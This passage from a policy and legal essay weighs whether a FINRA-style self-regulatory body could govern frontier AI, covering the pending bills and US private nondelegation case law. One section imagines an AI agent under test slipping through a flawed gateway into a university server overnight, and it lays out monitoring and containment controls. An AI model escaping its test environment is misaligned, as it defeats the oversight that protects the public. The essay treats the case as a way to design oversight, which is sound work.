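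Some critics reject any version in which the industry writes the rules. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in asking that government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

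That is wrong as a description of American law, since brokers and futures exchanges have policed themselves under supervision for decades, but it is stronger as a recommendation. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages as an SRO, including industry funding and high pay, but he doubts that it would, because it has never combined them in one agency. Congress has come closer than he suggests with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator that is funded by fees from banks and sets its own pay scales, though nobody there earns $1 million. An AI agency set up this way would write rules more slowly than an SRO and have more trouble hiring, but it would not have developers on its board.

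### Competing verifiers

Other proposals would let developers choose among private overseers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that the government license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional and would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, pending in April 2026, would similarly give legal benefits to developers that passed inspection by licensed verifiers. A state commission would set the standards.

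Competition among verifiers could produce better tests and let developers leave an incompetent verifier, but they could leave a strict one just as easily. Suppose one verifier takes six weeks to examine a model and finds a serious fault in one model out of five, while another takes two weeks and finds one in twenty. A developer in a hurry would choose the second, and the first would lose clients because it was more thorough. The comparison with credit-rating agencies fits competing verifiers much better than a single SRO.

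Thomas describes a version in which the government could withdraw a private body's certification after one member's safety lapse, ending legal protection for all its members. That would give careful developers a reason to avoid a lenient body, but this pressure would work poorly on a body with only one or two members. He also points out that someone has to check the verifiers' results, which may mean repeating much of their testing. Testing the verifiers with planted faults, as GAO suggested for the exchanges' software, would cost less than repeating everything.

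### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved towards direct regulation while the White House considers a self-regulatory organization. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
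|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards for internal and external use |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to Ball's approach, except that the government could also stop a model. Its July version put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of licensing verifiers. The commerce secretary could appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. That would speed up the appointment and make the regulator more dependent on the secretary.

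The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would turn the informal approvals of summer 2026 into a licensing system. Developers would at least know that they needed permission, but the agency would have to judge every covered release, so how long they waited would depend on its staffing.

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest, as CAISI could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Putting government testers inside the companies would address one of the main weaknesses of both verifiers and SROs, because officials would see models that no outsider uses. The testers might grow sympathetic to the people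 they worked beside, as bank examiners can, so the agency would need to rotate them.

Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers would start almost immediately. An SRO might not be quicker, because it would need a statute, a board and a supervising agency before its rules could bind anyone. The two approaches could also work together. The SAFE AI draft leaves a lot of technical detail unwritten, and CAISI could ask an SRO to propose it while keeping the final decision and the testing for itself. None of the three proposals is close to passing. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

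### A core principle for models under test

Containment is a good subject for a first core principle. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wanted to add language on it to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In the style of futures law, Congress might write:

> A frontier developer shall prevent any model under test from acting on computer systems outside the test, and shall promptly detect and stop any model that does so. Unless the supervising agency determines otherwise by rule, the developer shall have reasonable discretion over how it complies.

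The first sentence contains two duties because no barrier is perfect. A developer might have an excuse for an escape that nobody could have foreseen, but not for leaving the model loose overnight. The principle also avoids an exception in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens "outside a designed evaluation" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The principle applies during tests because that is when a new model is most likely to do something its developer has not seen before.

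"Outside the test" needs a boundary that the developer cannot move afterwards. The SRO's rules could require it to file a list, before each test, of every system the model may reach. The SRO could then propose an acceptable practice, which the agency would approve:

- Keep test machines off the internet. If a test needs a connection, pass all traffic through a gateway that allows only the listed addresses.
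- Store the gateway's logs where the model cannot alter them, and send the SRO a hash of them every night.
- Alert a named person on call within five minutes of any attempt to reach an unlisted address, and give that person the power to stop the test.
- Stage an escape every three months without warning the person on call, and record how long it takes to stop.

A developer that preferred another method would have to show that it worked as well.

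Suppose a developer called Alder copies the gateway but not the on-call rota. Its monitoring software collects alerts overnight and sends them to staff at 8 a.m. This lets Alder run tests around the clock without a night shift and finish testing a new model ten days sooner. One night at 1.40 a.m., an agent finds an unknown flaw in the gateway and gets into a university's server. Staff stop it at 8.20 a.m., six hours and 40 minutes later.

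| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alder's cloud provider sends its traffic records directly to the SRO. Software finds an address that is not on Alder's list. |
| 2 | Examiners collect Alder's logs and check them against the hash filed that night. The logs show the agent's route. |
| 3 | The SRO orders Alder to stop all tests that have outside connections. |
| 7 | The supervising agency confirms the order, which would otherwise have lapsed after five days. |
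| 40 | Alder refuses a settlement, and staff charge it with breaking both duties. |
| 90 | A hearing panel with no members from rival developers gives its decision. |
| 130 | Alder loses its appeal to the SRO's board. |
| 200 | The agency upholds the decision and publishes its reasons. Alder can now go to a federal appeals court. |

The panel dismisses the first charge because Alder's gateway followed the acceptable practice and nobody had known about the flaw. But the SRO has to correct the practice, or every developer that follows it will have the same flaw.

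The panel finds a breach on the second charge. Alder reasonably argues that the statute gives it discretion and that most alerts at night are false alarms. But its own staged escapes had also run until morning, and it had changed nothing, so it can't show that its method worked as well as a person on call.

Alder gained ten days. If the SRO estimates that it catches one such breach in three, a delay to Alder's next model must exceed 30 days to deter other developers, so the panel sets it at 45. The delay starts only after the agency has reviewed it, because it is doubtful that a private body can legally keep a product off the market. It applies to the next model Alder releases after the agency's decision, so that Alder cannot avoid it by appealing and releasing a model in the meantime. Only the independent governors vote on the appeal to the board, because every other developer would gain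 from delaying Alder's model.

The case begins well because the cloud provider supplies the first evidence. If Alder owned its data centre, the SRO might have learned nothing until the university complained or Alder reported itself. The comparison would also miss an agent that escaped through an approved address, such as a software download site. Examiners would then depend on Alder's logs, and on someone having looked for an attack among millions of ordinary downloads.

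## Can Congress give a private body this power?

In the Alder example, the industry body set the penalty, but the developer did not have to serve it until the supervising agency had reviewed it. The Constitution may require this order. American courts have accepted private regulators for decades on the condition that a government agency stays in charge, but they now disagree about how much control the agency must have.

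### Two coal cases

Courts apply a rule called the private nondelegation doctrine, which comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal. Under a 1935 law, if companies producing more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other company had to accept those hours. The Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that Congress had given power over an industry to private persons "whose interests may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

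Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the producers worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

A private body may therefore help an agency, as long as the agency makes the final decision. Four AI developers that could vote to halt a fifth developer's model would be in much the same position as the large mining companies of 1935, but they would be closer to the price boards of 1937 if they could only recommend that an agency halt it.

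### Expelling a broker before anyone reviews it

FINRA had survived many challenges under this doctrine before it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged customers improper fees and misused their money. The panel ordered Alpine to stop and expelled it, but the expulsion was on hold while Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and began an expedited case. An expulsion in that case could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

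In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine, a broker, would probably win its challenge to being expelled from FINRA before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A broker can do almost no securities business with the public outside FINRA, so Alpine might have closed before the SEC ruled, and a win would then have been of little use. The court let FINRA hold its hearing but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or Alpine had missed the deadline to ask for a review.

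This was a preliminary ruling, and the court did not finally decide whether FINRA's structure is constitutional or whether the government must appoint its officials. It also did not decide whether FINRA can impose lesser penalties before the SEC reviews them. A fine is easier to defend because FINRA can refund it. Blocking an AI model falls somewhere between a fine and an expulsion. A large developer could rely on its older models for a few months, but a start-up with only one model might not survive.

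### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to the authority's rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's choice. Congress soon gave the FTC power to change the rules itself, and the court then accepted the rulemaking arrangement.

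The Supreme Court considered a milder kind of delegation in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies a fee to fund subsidised phone and internet services, and a private company produces the financial forecasts used to set the fee. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* records that the Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three because the FCC had kept all decision-making authority. The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its forecasts before they take effect. Under the FCC's rules, the forecasts count as approved if the FCC takes no action for 14 days.

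The Supreme Court then told the lower courts to reconsider the horse-racing cases in light of that decision, and they again disagreed with each other. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the whole law. Its chief judge wrote that the authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the authority's enforcement powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026).

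The Fifth Circuit judges objected that the authority could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without the FTC's permission. The FTC could reverse a fine only at the end of the process, and people who settled never reached the FTC. In one case, a vet had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

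The Sixth Circuit relied partly on the FTC's power to write rules restraining the authority's investigations. The Fifth Circuit answered that an agency cannot use a rule to take away powers that Congress gave to someone else. The disagreement matters less for a new AI law, because Congress could put the agency's controls in the statute and satisfy both courts. In its commentary *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons expects the racing law to return to the Supreme Court.

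### How the NFA compares

The horse-racing authority argued that it was no different from FINRA. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and its reasons are a useful checklist for assessing the NFA, which Congress modelled on FINRA's predecessor.

| Can the agency... | SEC and FINRA | CFTC and NFA | FTC and the racing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the body's rules? | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the amendment |
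| investigate and charge a member itself? | Yes | Yes | No |
| sue offenders in court? | Yes | Yes | No, only the authority can |
| remove the body's directors for misconduct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| end the body's role as regulator? | Yes | Yes | No |

The NFA therefore looks fairly safe. But the Fifth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional, and it noted that earlier cases upholding FINRA had not considered a challenge to its enforcement powers on these grounds.

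The NFA's emergency suspensions are probably the hardest of its powers to defend, because they can take effect before a hearing or a review by the CFTC. There is good reason to act quickly when a broker is stealing from customers. But the CFTC can also act quickly in an emergency by asking a court to freeze a broker's assets, so a judge might ask why the CFTC could not approve the suspension first.

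The CFTC's reviews can be perfunctory, and in 2026 the agency had a single commissioner. This may not matter legally, because courts have mostly looked at what powers an agency has, and much less at how carefully it uses them.

### A supervisor the president can dismiss

The doctrine requires a government agency to control the private body, and the president now has more control over the agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court held that the president can remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason. Since 1935, the Court had let Congress limit the grounds for removing them to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority reasoned that writing binding rules, holding hearings and suing companies are uses of executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president.

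The decision covers only the FTC, but similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors the same day. The decision may change less in practice at the CFTC, because its statute never expressly protected commissioners from removal. An AI supervisor inside the Commerce Department, which several of the 2026 proposals call for, would have answered to the president even before the decision.

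Thomas concluded that an AI regulator's independence must now come from its private board, which the president cannot dismiss. He would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. This independence is an advantage over a government agency, but the doctrine limits it. The Fifth Circuit counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors in FINRA's favour and noted that only the racing authority's own board could remove its directors. Thomas's AI body would be like the racing authority in this respect. His other controls might make up for it, because the agency overseeing the body could enforce the rules directly, approve its budget and penalise it for neglecting its duties.

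Each of those controls also gives the president influence. A president could not dismiss the board, but could protect a favoured developer by telling the agency to reject every penalty the board proposed. A president could also punish a developer out of spite by having the agency act without the board.

An independent board could still make such interference visible. If the law required the board to publish its findings and recommendation before the agency decided, the agency could overrule its own technical experts only in public. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish in full, but the board could publish its recommendation and send the details to Congress.

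The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also restrain presidents through procedure. It could require an agency to have a minimum number of commissioners before acting, or to act only with a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the other party. Either rule could stop an AI supervisor from acting, and a dangerous model might stay on the market because the Senate had not filled a seat. If the CFTC had needed three commissioners to approve a penalty in 2026, it could not have approved any.

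### Two legal critics of a FINRA for AI

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets and limited government, thinks a FINRA-like regulator for frontier AI would be unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint junior ones. FINRA's officials enforce federal law, but nobody appoints them in any of these ways. Morgan concludes that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, so Congress cannot copy it. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

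The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument against the racing authority, though it struck down the authority's enforcement powers on other grounds. It applied a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railway. A corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by a special law to pursue government objectives and gave the government permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The racing authority failed this test because it was a Delaware corporation that chose its own directors. FINRA is also a Delaware corporation, and the SEC does not choose most of FINRA's board.

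Morgan's argument would therefore probably succeed only if the Supreme Court changed its test, which is possible. Justice Department lawyers argued in 2007 that anyone with significant and continuing federal authority is an officer, whether or not the government employs them. The Court also took a broad view of executive power in *Slaughter*, which could make it less tolerant of private people exercising that power.

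Congress could protect an AI regulator from industry control by having the president appoint most of its board. Under the Amtrak test, the regulator would then probably count as part of the government, and the president could probably dismiss those members. Congress could reduce this risk by recognising a corporation that developers had already set up, as it did in horse racing, and letting its board choose later members, but the public would then have less control over the board.

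Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, is more open to private regulation. In the abstract of his article *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he says there is a serious case for giving private experts substantial authority. Besides the usual points about expertise and speed, he argues that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the US government. But he calls this case incomplete, because self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional obstacles that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

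His point about other countries shows how hard those obstacles are to avoid. Firmer control by an American agency makes the evaluator more likely to survive a challenge in an American court, but it also makes the evaluator look less independent to foreign governments.

### Which powers an AI body could use alone

The essay from the Cato Institute offers a sensible way to sort an AI body's powers: the more a power coerces a developer, the more government control it needs. Applied to the rulings so far, that gives roughly the following:

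| Power | Legal position | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Research, voluntary tests and published advice | The body can act alone | None |
| Binding safety rules | The agency must be able to reject and rewrite them | Up to 60 days in horse racing |
| Routine inspections and requests for records | Probably safe if the agency can also investigate and can overrule the body | Little |
| Fines | Uncertain; safer if payment waits for the agency's review | Little, since the money can wait |
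| Subpoenas and lawsuits | Best left to the agency | Depends on the agency |
| Blocking a model or expelling a developer | The agency should approve first | From hours to months |

A developer would agree to inspections when it joined the body, but that agreement would do little to defend the inspection power in court if the law makes membership compulsory. Horse owners also had to agree to searches, and the Fifth Circuit still ruled against the racing authority's powers. Congress should therefore give the agency the power to stop an inspection or take it over.

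It also matters who decides a case. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the racing authority's directors were regulating their competitors, partly because the law barred people with a financial interest in the horses from the board. A body whose directors were elected by AI developers could not use that defense. Keeping those directors off disciplinary panels would help, as would having the agency decide the case afresh.

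Prior approval takes longest when the body wants to block a model. Congress could require an agency to certify every release, so that the body's tests were only advice, as the coal boards' prices were. If developers released 72 models a year and the agency took three days to sign each certificate, the delays would total 216 days, mostly for models with nothing wrong with them. If only the six models that failed a test had to wait, and each review took 20 days, the total would be 120 days. But an official would have to order each of those six delays, because a private body's test result might otherwise block a release by itself.

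The Cato Institute essay suggests fixed deadlines for the agency and a single designated court for appeals. Congress could also let a developer release a disputed model with temporary safeguards while it appeals. That could work for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights are published.

For emergencies, the agency could keep an official on duty who can sign a short suspension. If the body's staff found a dangerous fault at 9 a.m. and the official signed at noon, the need for prior approval would have delayed the suspension by three hours. The official would need a proper appointment and enough technical knowledge to refuse a weak request. In the Alder example, the industry body stopped the developer's tests on day 3 and the agency confirmed the order on day 7. To be safe in the Fifth Circuit, Congress should require the official's signature on day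 3.
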